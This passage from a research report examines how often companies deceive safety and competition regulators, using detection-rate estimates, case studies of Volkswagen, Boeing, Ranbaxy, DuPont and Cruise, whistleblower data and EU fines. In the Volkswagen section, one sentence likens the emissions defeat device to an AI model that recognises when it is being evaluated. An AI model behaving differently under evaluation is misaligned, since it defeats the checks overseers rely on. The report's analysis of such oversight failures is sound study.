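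This method also leaves out companies that have never been caught, which are presumably the hardest to catch, so its result is another upper limit on the detection rate. VoxEU's *Do European fines deter price fixing* says that no reliable estimate of the rate exists, because it would require information about undiscovered cartels. That seems right for the rate itself, but an upper limit is still useful, and three methods or data sets for the US and the EU put it at under 20% in most years.

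### Annual and lifetime detection

A 15% chance of being caught each year can add up to more than a one-third chance of ever being caught. Misconduct that lasts six years, for example, has a 62% chance of coming to light (1 − 0.85^6).

| Annual detection rate | Caught within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 6 years | Within 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 26% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 47% | 65% |
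| 15% | 15% | 39% | 62% | 80% |
| 25% | 25% | 58% | 82% | 94% |

These figures hold only if every offender faces the same risk of detection each year. Suppose instead that half of offenders face a 30% annual risk and the other half face none. The average risk in the first year is still 15%, but after six years only 44% of offenders have been caught, and that share can never exceed 50%. Since real offenders surely differ in how well they hide, the table probably overstates how much misconduct is eventually detected.

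The Andersen estimate is between an annual and a lifetime rate because it compares what came to light over 25 months. A one-third chance of detection over that period is about 18% a year. If the remaining frauds at ordinary companies had continued to be detected at that pace, more than a third would eventually have been found, and the 10% estimate of prevalence would be too high.

Dyck and colleagues argue against this using the same 2004–2006 comparison. If the new auditors had merely found problems early, former Andersen clients should have had fewer left to expose in those years. Ordinary companies did correct their accounts 12% more often, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The argument is reasonable but doesn't settle the matter. The 10% figure is a minimum only if most of the fraud that ordinary companies were still hiding at the end of 2003 was never exposed.

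### Comparing inspectors

An inspection can find nothing because there was no violation or because the inspector missed it. Detection-controlled estimation accounts for both possibilities by estimating two equations together, one for the chance that a violation exists and one for the chance that the inspector finds it. The method relies on the fact that some inspectors find more violations than others.

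Suppose two inspectors visit nuclear plants that are the same on average, and neither chooses which plants to visit. Inspector A finds violations on 40% of visits and inspector B on 20%. B must then be failing to find violations on at least half of the visits where there are any.

*The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein, 1989) applied this approach to more than 1,000 inspections by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The analysis allowed detection rates to vary between inspectors and violations to persist from one inspection to the next. Persistence matters because a problem that one inspector finds in June may already have existed in March, when another reported nothing. Feinstein also studied the link between undetected violations and "abnormal occurrences" at the plants. This is a valuable test in principle, because a violation that inspectors miss may still contribute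 to an event that gets recorded.

Feinstein's *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (1991) used the same approach to produce an overall figure for US income tax. It used audits of tax returns from 1982 and 1985 and allowed for examiners who find only part of the missing income. The average examiner found about half of the income that taxpayers had failed to report. How much evasion an audit found depended at least as much on the examiner as on the taxpayer.

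Comparing inspectors shows who misses more, but it is harder to tell how much they all miss. In the nuclear example, A might find every violation, in which case 40% of plants have one and B's detection rate is 50%. Or A might find only half, in which case 80% of plants have one and B's rate is 25%. Both cases would produce the same inspection results. To choose between them, researchers need further assumptions, such as a particular statistical distribution for the violations. Feinstein urges caution about the 50% figure for this reason.

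### What the rates apply to

None of these figures measures how often false safety reports are detected. The Andersen study is about misleading investors, which overlaps with misleading a regulator because listed companies file their accounts with the SEC. But accounts follow detailed standards, and an outside auditor checks them every year. Cartel members are hiding an agreement and may never send an authority a false document. The nuclear study comes from a safety regulator, but it covers any kind of violation that inspectors might find at a plant.

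A false tax return is the closest in form to a firm misleading its regulator, since it is an untrue report to the authority that relies on it. But individuals rather than firms filed these returns, and the 50% detection rate applies only once an examiner has started an audit. If an authority audited one return in ten at random and examiners found half of the missing income in each, it would detect only 5% of all missing income.

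To estimate a detection rate for safety reports, researchers would need an event like the Andersen collapse in a safety-regulated industry. If a laboratory that tested a fifth of all gas heaters suddenly closed and new laboratories retested all its customers' heaters, researchers could compare the faults found in the retests with those that came to light at other manufacturers. They would also need to check, as Dyck and colleagues did, that the closed laboratory's customers had not been worse than the others from the start.

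## How have firms deceived safety regulators?

Court papers and settlements describe in detail how five well-known companies deceived regulators, each by a different method. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the emissions test. Boeing employees kept a change to the 737 MAX's flight controls from the officials who decided how much training pilots needed. Ranbaxy gave false dates for its drug tests, DuPont allegedly withheld findings about a toxic chemical, and Cruise left the worst part of a crash out of its report. All except DuPont admitted deceiving the regulator, and none of the five went to trial on the charge.

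### Volkswagen: software that recognised the test

A manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a new car in the US. It must submit results from a standard laboratory test, in which the car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. It must also describe and justify every device that changes how the emission controls work. The EPA does not certify cars with a "defeat device", meaning one that weakens the controls in normal driving without a permitted reason. California's Air Resources Board runs a parallel approval process.

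Volkswagen admitted in the Justice Department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* that it had cheated on US emissions tests. In 2006, its engineers were designing a diesel engine for the US market. Their supervisors realised that they couldn't meet the new limits on nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, and still build a car that enough people would buy. The supervisors had the engineers write software that recognised the sequence of speeds used in the tests. The car cleaned its exhaust well enough to pass during a test but cut back its emission controls on the road, where its nitrogen oxide emissions sometimes rose to 35 times the US standard.

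The method worked because the test was public and the same every time. An AI model that can tell when it is being evaluated creates a similar problem. Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, used a different trick for cars with larger engines. These cars inject a fluid into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. Audi's software injected less of it outside the test, so the cars could have a smaller fluid tank and more luggage space.

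Some employees objected early on. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that the software was pure test-cheating and that they absolutely could not use it in the US. That November, engineers took their objections to the head of engine development, who told them to go ahead and, in effect, not to get caught.

In 2012 some of the Volkswagen cars began to break down. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They explained this to two senior supervisors, who both told them to destroy the document they had presented. The engineers then changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched only when they detected a test. To make detection more reliable, the new version also checked whether the steering wheel was turning, since testers don't steer a car on rollers. Volkswagen installed the update in cars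 that customers already owned, and told regulators that it was an improvement.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the cheating by measuring emissions on the road. In March 2014 they reported that two of the three cars they had tested, both Volkswagens, emitted up to about 40 times the limit. California's regulators then ran their own tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions for more than a year. Volkswagen's staff blamed driving patterns and technical faults. In March 2015 Audi told California that its larger engines did not have the problem, and the state approved them the next day.

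The regulators eventually threatened not to certify the 2016 models. Volkswagen supervisors approved a script that would have continued the concealment at a meeting on August 19, 2015, but one employee ignored it and told the regulators that the cars behaved differently in tests. Volkswagen formally admitted using a defeat device on September 3. Until November, more than nine years after the scheme began, it continued to deny that the larger engines had one. Around the time of the first admission, about 40 employees deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered.

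Volkswagen pleaded guilty in March 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. Its general counsel told the judge it was pleading guilty "because it is guilty on all three counts" (Fortune, 2017). The criminal fine was $2.8 billion. Prosecutors had put the loss at about $8.5 billion, after halving it to allow for the risk of losing at trial, and sentencing guidelines set the minimum fine at twice that, or $17.1 billion. A discount of roughly 20% for cooperation reduced this to about $13.7 billion. Prosecutors then subtracted the $11 billion Volkswagen had already agreed to pay in compensation and for reducing pollution.

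The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* includes $1.5 billion in civil penalties in that amount. Two earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion bring the total to about $20 billion for roughly 585,000 cars. The civil claims remain allegations except where Volkswagen admitted the facts. The plea describes supervisors below the management board, so it doesn't establish what the board knew. A grand jury also indicted six executives and employees. One, Oliver Schmidt, later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to seven years in prison.

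### Boeing: a change that one office never heard about

The 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that many pilots already flew. The Aircraft Evaluation Group, an office within the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had to decide how much extra training those pilots needed and publish its decision in a report for airlines. Boeing, which put the cost of full simulator training at $243.6 million, had a financial interest in the decision.

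The case concerns the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the plane's nose down automatically. During development, Boeing extended it to also operate at lower speeds, such as those shortly after take-off. Two of Boeing's technical pilots discovered this in November 2016 and concealed it from the evaluation group, according to a Justice Department statement quoted by The Gate. In January 2017 a Boeing employee emailed the group about its draft report, writing "Delete MCAS, recall we decided we weren't going to cover it", as quoted in the Justice Department's charge. The employee's stated reason was that MCAS operated only far outside normal flying conditions. The group's final report did not mention MCAS.

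Two 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. MCAS had activated on both flights. The evaluation group learned of the change only after the first crash, about two years after the technical pilots did.

Boeing told some FAA staff about the change, but the office responsible for training was unaware of it. The Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) acknowledges that other Boeing employees had described the extended system to FAA staff who were judging whether the plane was airworthy.

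Boeing entered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge and later drop it if the company keeps to agreed terms. It admitted the facts behind a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to pay $2.51 billion: $1.77 billion to compensate airlines, less whatever it had already paid them; $500 million for the victims' families; and a fine of $243.6 million. The fine equaled the amount Boeing expected to save on simulator training. Prosecutors did not ask for an independent monitor because, they said, the misconduct was not widespread and senior management had not facilitated it.

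Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, who had been the 737 MAX's chief technical pilot. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth acquitted him on all four counts of wire fraud. The verdict does not disprove Boeing's admission, since Forkner faced a different charge and the jury had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt. But Boeing made its admission as part of a deal, and the only jury that heard the evidence did not convict. It is well established that the evaluation group received incomplete information, but much less certain that any particular employee meant to deceive it.

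The Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company* records that in May 2024 prosecutors found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. In July Boeing agreed to plead guilty to the conspiracy charge. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal on December 5, 2024, objecting to the role of diversity in choosing a monitor and to how little say the court would have over the monitor's work.

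Prosecutors then agreed to drop the charge under the Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), in which Boeing admitted that its conduct broke the law. The total fine doubled to $487.2 million, the legal maximum, but Boeing had already paid half of it. Boeing also had to pay the crash victims' families another $444.5 million and spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor.

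O'Connor dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025, saying he had no authority to refuse, though he thought the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public" (Insurance Journal, 2026). Some of the families appealed and lost on March 31, 2026. The Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that the 2021 agreement no longer bound anyone, that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately in 2025, and that the court had no power to review the dismissal itself. The families' lawyer complained in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now called it too late. In May the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Payments from the second fund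 for families were due to start in September, according to the aviation journalist Ryan (*Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*, 2026). Prosecutors can still refile the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement.

The families and prosecutors also disagreed about how much Boeing was responsible for. Prosecutors did not at first regard the passengers as victims of the crime and did not consult the families before signing the 2021 agreement. O'Connor ruled in October 2022 that the conspiracy had directly harmed the families who brought the challenge. In 2024, when the plea deal was before him, a group of families led by Ryan asked him to consider *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (Ryan, 2024), a much longer account than the 55 facts Boeing and the government had agreed on.

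### Ranbaxy: tests on the wrong dates

A drug company has to show that its medicines stay effective until their expiry date. It stores samples under controlled conditions, tests them at set intervals and reports the results to the FDA every year. It must also tell the agency when a drug on the market fails to meet its specifications.

In May 2013 the US subsidiary of Ranbaxy, a large Indian maker of generic drugs, pleaded guilty to seven felonies. Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013) reports that the subsidiary admitted selling substandard drugs from two Indian factories, failing to file required reports, and making material false statements to the FDA. Three of the charges were over the drugs and four were over false statements, according to International Business Times.

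In annual reports filed in 2006 and 2007, the company falsely dated tests on several antibiotics weeks or months earlier than it had run them. It had also run some tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, when they should have been months apart. The reports did not mention that samples had sat in a refrigerator for unknown periods before testing.

False dates can make test results worthless even if every measurement is real. Suppose a laboratory is meant to test a drug after three, six and nine months. If it instead tests three samples from the same batch in a single week and reports them under the planned dates, the results will look almost identical and the drug will seem stable. Storing the samples in a refrigerator makes the results even more misleading, because cold slows the decay that the tests should reveal.

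Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive, exposed the company. He contacted the FDA in 2005 and later sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person bring a case on the government's behalf. *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling 'adulterated drugs'* (Eban, 2013) reports that the court unsealed the lawsuit on the day of the guilty plea. Ranbaxy pleaded guilty about eight years after Thakur first alerted the FDA, and it filed the false annual reports in between.

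The generic drug maker Ranbaxy paid $500 million to resolve cases over its drug manufacturing, made up of a $130 million fine, a $20 million forfeiture and $350 million for civil claims (Bloomberg Law, *Generic Firm Ranbaxy Pays $500 Million To Resolve Cases Over Rx Manufacturing*, 2013). The company was already under a court order from 2012. It said the conduct was several years old and that its current managers had cooperated fully.

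The company pleaded guilty to far less than Thakur alleged. He described invented data for many drugs sold in many countries, but the company admitted to false statements about particular batches from one factory. The wider claims may well be true, but no court has ruled on them.

### DuPont: findings that never reached the EPA

The Toxic Substances Control Act requires companies to tell the EPA immediately if they learn that a chemical poses a substantial risk to health or the environment. The EPA alleged in 2004 that DuPont had repeatedly failed to report such risks from perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA) between June 1981 and March 2001. DuPont used PFOA to make Teflon products at a plant in West Virginia.

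According to the EPA, DuPont found PFOA in the blood of pregnant workers in 1981 and learned that it had passed to at least one worker's fetus. The company later found PFOA in local drinking water. The EPA also complained that DuPont had not disclosed the results of studies on possible birth defects (Inside Justice, *Record EPA Penalty Calls for Action, Not Celebration*).

The EPA had little chance of noticing these omissions, because it would have received nothing from DuPont whether the company had found no risk or had failed to report one. The findings came out through a lawsuit, when Robert Bilott, a lawyer for a farmer whose cattle were dying near the plant's landfill, obtained internal DuPont documents. He sent them to the agency in March 2001.

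DuPont settled in December 2005 for a penalty of $10.25 million and another $6.25 million for environmental projects. The EPA (2005) called this the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained, but it was small compared with the legal maximum. The law allowed up to $25,000 for each day of a violation before January 30, 1997, and up to $27,500 a day after that. If DuPont had withheld one reportable finding for the whole period, the penalty for that finding alone could have reached about $184 million, ignoring any time limit on old violations. The settlement covered eight alleged violations, seven of them about reporting risks, according to ENR.

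DuPont settled "without any admission of liability", so the EPA's claims remain allegations. Even the EPA's enforcement chief wrote of an "alleged failure" when asking the agency's appeals board to approve the deal (Nakayama, *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order*, 2005). A DuPont spokesperson said the company had read the reporting rules differently from the EPA (*DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades*, 2005).

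That defence has some merit, because companies have to judge for themselves what counts as a "substantial risk". It is less convincing for the 1981 finding. If the EPA's account is right, DuPont knew that an industrial chemical was reaching an unborn child, and reporting it would have been a small burden even if the company thought the risk was low.

A federal criminal investigation was still open when DuPont settled with the EPA, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *DuPont fined $16.5 million by the EPA*, but it never led to charges. People living near the plant obtained much more money than the EPA did. DuPont had set aside $108 million to settle a class action over polluted water, and agreed to medical monitoring that could cost up to $235 million more. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay about $671 million to settle about 3,550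 injury claims. These payments were for pollution and illness, not for misleading the regulator.

### Cruise: a crash report without the dragging

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. According to prosecutors, the car ran over her and stopped, but it did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over to the side of the road and dragged her more than 20 feet (Local News Matters, 2024).

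Companies must report such crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for road safety. Cruise's report described the collision but left out the dragging. It therefore covered only the part of the crash that a human driver had caused and that the robotaxi could hardly have avoided, and omitted the robotaxi's own serious error.

Cruise planned to play the full video at its first meetings with regulators, but connection problems sometimes prevented this. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise's staff never mentioned the dragging aloud, preferring to let the "video speak for itself". California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that it saw only part of the video and learned of the dragging from another agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24. Cruise mentioned the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA (Smith, 2024),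 so the federal record was incomplete for about a month at most.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In January 2024 Cruise published the law firm's findings, which blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Quinn Emanuel said the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. Ten months later, prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise admitted the offence, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

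These accounts of Cruise's intent are hard to reconcile. Quinn Emanuel was working for the companies it was investigating, and Smith notes that it reported nothing about GM's internal discussions. Cruise's admission went against its interest, which normally makes a statement more credible, but it also let Cruise avoid a trial in return for a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (Claims Journal, 2024). The report was certainly incomplete. The evidence that Cruise intended to obstruct the investigation is reasonably good, but no court has tested it.

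NHTSA had separately fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). Cruise also paid California's utilities commission $112,500. Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* reported that prosecutors gave Cruise credit for investigating promptly and offering to cooperate.

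### What the cases share

| Firm | How long the regulator lacked the truth | What exposed it | Firm's position | Approximate cost of US settlements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volkswagen | Over 9 years | Emissions tests on the road | Pleaded guilty | $20 billion |
| Boeing | About 2 years | A fatal crash | Admitted the facts; charge dropped | $3.7 billion, including $455 million of its own compliance spending |
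| Ranbaxy | At least 2 years of false reports | An insider | Pleaded guilty | $500 million |
| DuPont | Up to 20 years (alleged) | Documents from a lawsuit | Denied liability | $16.5 million, excluding pollution and injury claims |
| Cruise | About a month at most | Video and contact between agencies | Admitted the offence; prosecution deferred | $2.1 million |

In all five cases, the company had the important facts in its records before the regulator knew them, although for DuPont this claim rests partly on the EPA's allegations. The regulator relied on the company's documents, and the truth came out through something other than a routine review of them.

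Much of what the companies submitted was true. Volkswagen's cars did pass the laboratory test, Boeing told some FAA staff about MCAS, and the first part of Cruise's crash report was accurate. A regulator could have checked each statement separately, confirmed many of them, and still reached the wrong decision.

The cases involved both honest mistakes and deliberate deception. Volkswagen's supervisors clearly knew they were cheating. At Boeing and Cruise, poor communication may explain part of what happened, but the companies' admissions do not show how much.

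These five cases cannot show how often firms deceive regulators, because famous cases are a biased sample. A deception is unlikely to become famous if it causes no crash, leaves no measurable pollution and goes unreported by employees.

Chance also played a large part in which cases came to light. The West Virginia researchers tested only three cars. If they had picked three from other manufacturers, Volkswagen might have kept selling its diesels for several more years.

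## Who uncovers the deception, and what happens to the firm?

Employees exposed about as many large US corporate frauds between 1996 and 2004 as auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission combined. A firm's losses after exposure depend heavily on whom it harmed. Companies that lie to investors lose much more from damage to their reputation than from legal penalties, while companies that pollute lose little beyond the legal penalty. When the European Commission fines a company only for giving it false information about a merger, the fine is usually small compared with the deal's value.

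### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, began with 2,171 shareholder class actions. They kept only large US companies and removed weak lawsuits, which left 216 alleged frauds. For each one, they read about 800 news articles to find out who had set off the scandal. At Enron, for example, they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the media called the whistleblower.

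In 64 cases the company itself revealed the fraud, usually after a change of managers or during a financial crisis. Employees or outsiders exposed the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
| --- | --- |
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
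| Law firms | 3% |

Some of these percentages are uncertain. Short sellers rarely reveal themselves as the source, so Dyck and colleagues credited them whenever bets against the company's stock had been unusually high in the previous three months. The figure for employees may be too low, since a journalist's scoop can come from an employee's secret tip. Journalists concentrate on big scandals and are unlikely to cover a technical violation at a little-known company, so their share rises to 24% when frauds are weighted by how much the company and its advisers paid.

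Employees, analysts and industry regulators learn a lot about a company in the course of their normal work, whereas the SEC has to look for fraud with few clues. An industry regulator may come across false accounts while using its powers for something else. But all of these frauds were against investors, so they don't show that the regulator is good at spotting lies in the reports it receives itself. In the five safety cases, routine review of company documents exposed none of the deceptions.

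### Do rewards bring people forward?

Someone who reports fraud against the US government can sue under the False Claims Act, as Dinesh Thakur did over Ranbaxy, and receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Such rewards are much more likely in health care than in most other industries, because the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries.

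The study tested several other explanations for this gap. Weak lawsuits were less common in health care than in other industries, which suggests that rewards don't simply attract false accusations. Employees in regulated industries generally were no more likely to expose fraud, so regulation probably isn't the reason. The gap also remained after adjusting for how hierarchical companies in each industry are. However, the percentages correspond to only about 9 of 22 health care cases and 18 of 130 others, and something else about health care could explain part of the difference.

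Exposing a fraud usually hurts an employee's career. More than a third of the employees who exposed one hid their identity. Of those who gave their names, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their job. Three whose lawsuits had settled received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, but only after waiting five to ten years. Among auditors, half of those who exposed a client's fraud lost the client, compared with about 15% of those whose client's fraud came out some other way.

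Protection from dismissal seems to have done less than money to get employees to report fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened legal protection for employees who report fraud but offered them no reward. Afterwards, the share of frauds that employees exposed fell from 18% to 13%. There is no sign that the protection helped, but the drop doesn't prove it was useless. The auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period, so everyone else's combined share had to fall.

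In 2010, Congress created a programme to reward people who report violations of securities law. The SEC pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. It awarded more than $255 million to 47 people in the year to September 2024 (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2024) and just over $60 million to 48 people the following year (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). The average award therefore fell from about $5.4 million to $1.3 million.

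The decline may be continuing. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided in that quarter, after the lowest annual total since 2017. In August, Wang's (2026) *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* reported that total awards were slightly ahead of the previous year's but that the average was lower than ever. Both articles come from a news site that campaigns for whistleblowers. Awards depend on the penalties the SEC collects, so a year with few big cases produces low awards even if the SEC is as generous as before.

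But the reason for the decline hardly matters to an employee deciding whether to risk a career, because they can't count on a reward either way. The SEC's 2025 report describes a whistleblower who identified key witnesses and saved investigators a lot of time, but received no payment because the SEC had not yet collected any money.

The number of tips is a poor guide to how much fraud employees report. Two people sent about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips the SEC received in 2025. The award figures also don't show how many frauds would have stayed hidden without the programme. The health care comparison is better evidence that rewards work, although its numbers are small.

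### Fines for misleading the European Commission

Most of the large payments in the safety cases combined punishment for deceiving a regulator with compensation for crashes, pollution or substandard drugs. EU merger law treats misleading the regulator as a separate offence. The European Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide turnover for giving a false or misleading answer during a merger review, even if the company was only negligent and whether or not the answer affected the decision.

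When Facebook was buying WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link the accounts. The Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) explains that matching had already been possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew this. Facebook acknowledged the breach. The merger approval stood because the Commission had also considered what would happen if matching were possible.

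In January 2017, General Electric (GE) gave the European Commission false information about its purchase of LM Wind, a maker of wind turbine blades. GE said it was not developing any offshore turbine more powerful than its existing 6-megawatt model, but it was already developing and marketing a 12-megawatt one. Nine days later, a customer wrote to the Commission, unprompted, about GE's plans. In *Case M.8436* (2019), the Commission found that GE had been negligent and fined it €52 million. The Commission concluded that it would probably not have discovered the truth without the customer's letter.

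GE argued that it had mentioned the project earlier and had quickly filed a corrected application. The Commission replied that GE had understated how far the project had advanced, and gave no credit for the correction because the offence was complete as soon as GE filed the false form.

Sigma-Aldrich, a US chemicals company, misled the European Commission in a way that changed the outcome of a merger review. In 2015 the Commission allowed Merck to buy the company on condition that the two sold most of Sigma-Aldrich's European business in solvents and similar laboratory chemicals. Sigma-Aldrich did not disclose iCap, a packaging project for products in that business. A third party told the Commission in 2016 that iCap had been left out of the sale, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Sigma-Aldrich €7.5 million for providing misleading information during Merck takeover*. The Commission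 also found signs that Sigma-Aldrich had wanted to keep the project from the buyer of that business.

Sigma-Aldrich argued that its answers had been about research on products, not packaging. The European Commission replied in its full decision that it had asked about any research agreements related to these chemicals, and that Sigma-Aldrich had never pointed out the distinction. The Commission would have required the companies to include iCap in the sale if it had known about the project. The law firm Slaughter and May (2021) noted that the Commission considered the breaches particularly serious, partly because iCap was secret and Sigma-Aldrich was the only source of information about it.

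The most recent fine came in October 2026, when the Commission fined the Irish building materials group Kingspan €40 million for misleading it about a planned takeover of a Slovenian competitor, which never went ahead, according to The Irish Times' *Kingspan faces €40m fine over abandoned deal for Slovenian rival* (2026). While the case was open, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that Kingspan's annual revenue was €8.1 billion and that the 1% limit applied to each breach. That puts the limit for one breach at about €81 million.

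Facebook's revenue was about $27.6 billion in 2016 and GE's was about $122 billion in 2018, so their limits were roughly $276 million and $1.2 billion per breach. Sigma-Aldrich's sales of about $2.8 billion in 2014, its last full year before the takeover, suggest a limit of around $28 million, but this is only a rough guide because the legal limit depends on turnover in the year before the fine. Rappler, a news site, put the price of WhatsApp at $19 billion, and BloombergQuint's *GE Fined $58 Million as EU Cracks Down on Bad Merger Info* put that of LM Wind at €1.5 billion. Merck paid about $17 billion for Sigma-Aldrich.

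| Company and year of fine | Fine | Share of the limit for one breach | Price of the deal | Fine as a share of the price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook, 2017 | €110 million | about 43% | $19 billion | 0.6% |
| GE, 2019 | €52 million | about 5% | €1.5 billion | 3.5% |
| Sigma-Aldrich, 2021 | €7.5 million | about 30% | $17 billion | 0.05% |
| Kingspan, 2026 | €40 million | about 50% | Deal abandoned | |

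Facebook committed two breaches and Sigma-Aldrich three, so their fines were about 22% and 11% of the maximum the Commission could have imposed. Sigma-Aldrich paid the least of the four, although its false answers changed the Commission's decision. It also had the lowest turnover and therefore the lowest limit. A limit based on turnover makes the fine depend more on the company's size than on what it stood to gain from misleading the Commission.

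In another case, which is still open, the Commission formally accused the US investment firm KKR in October 2026 of giving incorrect or misleading information about its purchase of NetCo, Telecom Italia's fixed-line network (The Brussels Times' *EU accuses US firm of misleading data in key telecom merger probe* (2026)). The Commission has reached only a preliminary view. Law360's *EU Says PE Firm KKR May Have Misled Merger Review* puts the deal at $23.7 billion. When the investigation opened, KKR said it had cooperated in good faith and provided accurate information, according to the Italian financial news site BeBeez.

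The Commission has also begun to fine companies for incomplete answers outside merger reviews. Debevoise's *European Commission Imposes First Fine for Incomplete Information in Antitrust Probe* (2025) describes a fine of about €172,000 for Eurofield, an artificial turf company. Eurofield left documents out of its first reply, and after the Commission raised concerns, its second reply was also incomplete.

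By 2021 the Commission had imposed only three fines for false information under merger rules that took effect in 2004, although it reviews hundreds of mergers a year. WhatsApp's own announcement exposed Facebook, a customer exposed GE, and a third party exposed Sigma-Aldrich. Without those disclosures, the Commission might well have found none of the three cases, so the low number of fines does not mean that false answers are rare.

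### Deferred prosecution, repeat offences and individual blame

A deferred prosecution agreement, like those that Boeing and Cruise signed, gives prosecutors an admission without a trial. It deters further offences only if the company believes that breaking the terms will lead to prosecution. Boeing's case gives some reason to doubt that it will. Prosecutors found that Boeing had broken its agreement but later dropped the charge in a deal that included another fine and more money for the victims' families. But Boeing's breach was an inadequate anti-fraud programme rather than a new deception, so the case is little evidence of how often companies deceive regulators again.

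Cartel data provide better figures on repeat offending. In Ormosi's data on cartels that the European Commission caught, 19% of the companies were repeat offenders. The true share is probably higher, because many cartels go undetected. If the Commission discovered only half of the companies that joined a second cartel, the true share would be 38%. But a large company that sells in many markets may belong to two cartels at the same time, and then the second offence doesn't show that punishment for the first one failed.

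Prosecuting individuals has had mixed results. Volkswagen's Oliver Schmidt went to prison, but a jury acquitted the only Boeing employee prosecutors charged. Proving what one person knew is hard when several offices each had part of the information.

The threat of personal liability can also help expose a deception. Dyck and colleagues found that a wish to avoid liability seemed relevant for 35% of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names (about six people), while 29% (about five) had sued for a reward. An employee who could go to prison over a false report has a reason to speak up before a colleague does. But the same threat may keep people quiet if they have already signed the report.

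### When lost reputation costs more than the penalty

When a deception is exposed, the fall in the company's share price can show how much investors expect it to cost the company, including lost business. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 companies that the SEC had acted against for misrepresenting their finances between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged only $23.5 million per company. The loss from damaged reputation was more than 7.5 times all legal and regulatory penalties combined. This loss is the drop in expected future profits that results when sales fall and lenders and suppliers demand better terms.

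According to a summary from the University of Washington, when the truth came out, a company lost each dollar by which it had inflated its market value, plus another $3.08. Of that $3.08, $0.36 was for expected legal penalties and $2.71 was for lost reputation. A company that had inflated its value by $100 million would lose a little over $400 million. The reputational loss is what remains of the fall in value after subtracting the inflated amount and the expected penalties, so it may include the effect of other bad news, such as a discovery that the managers are incompetent.

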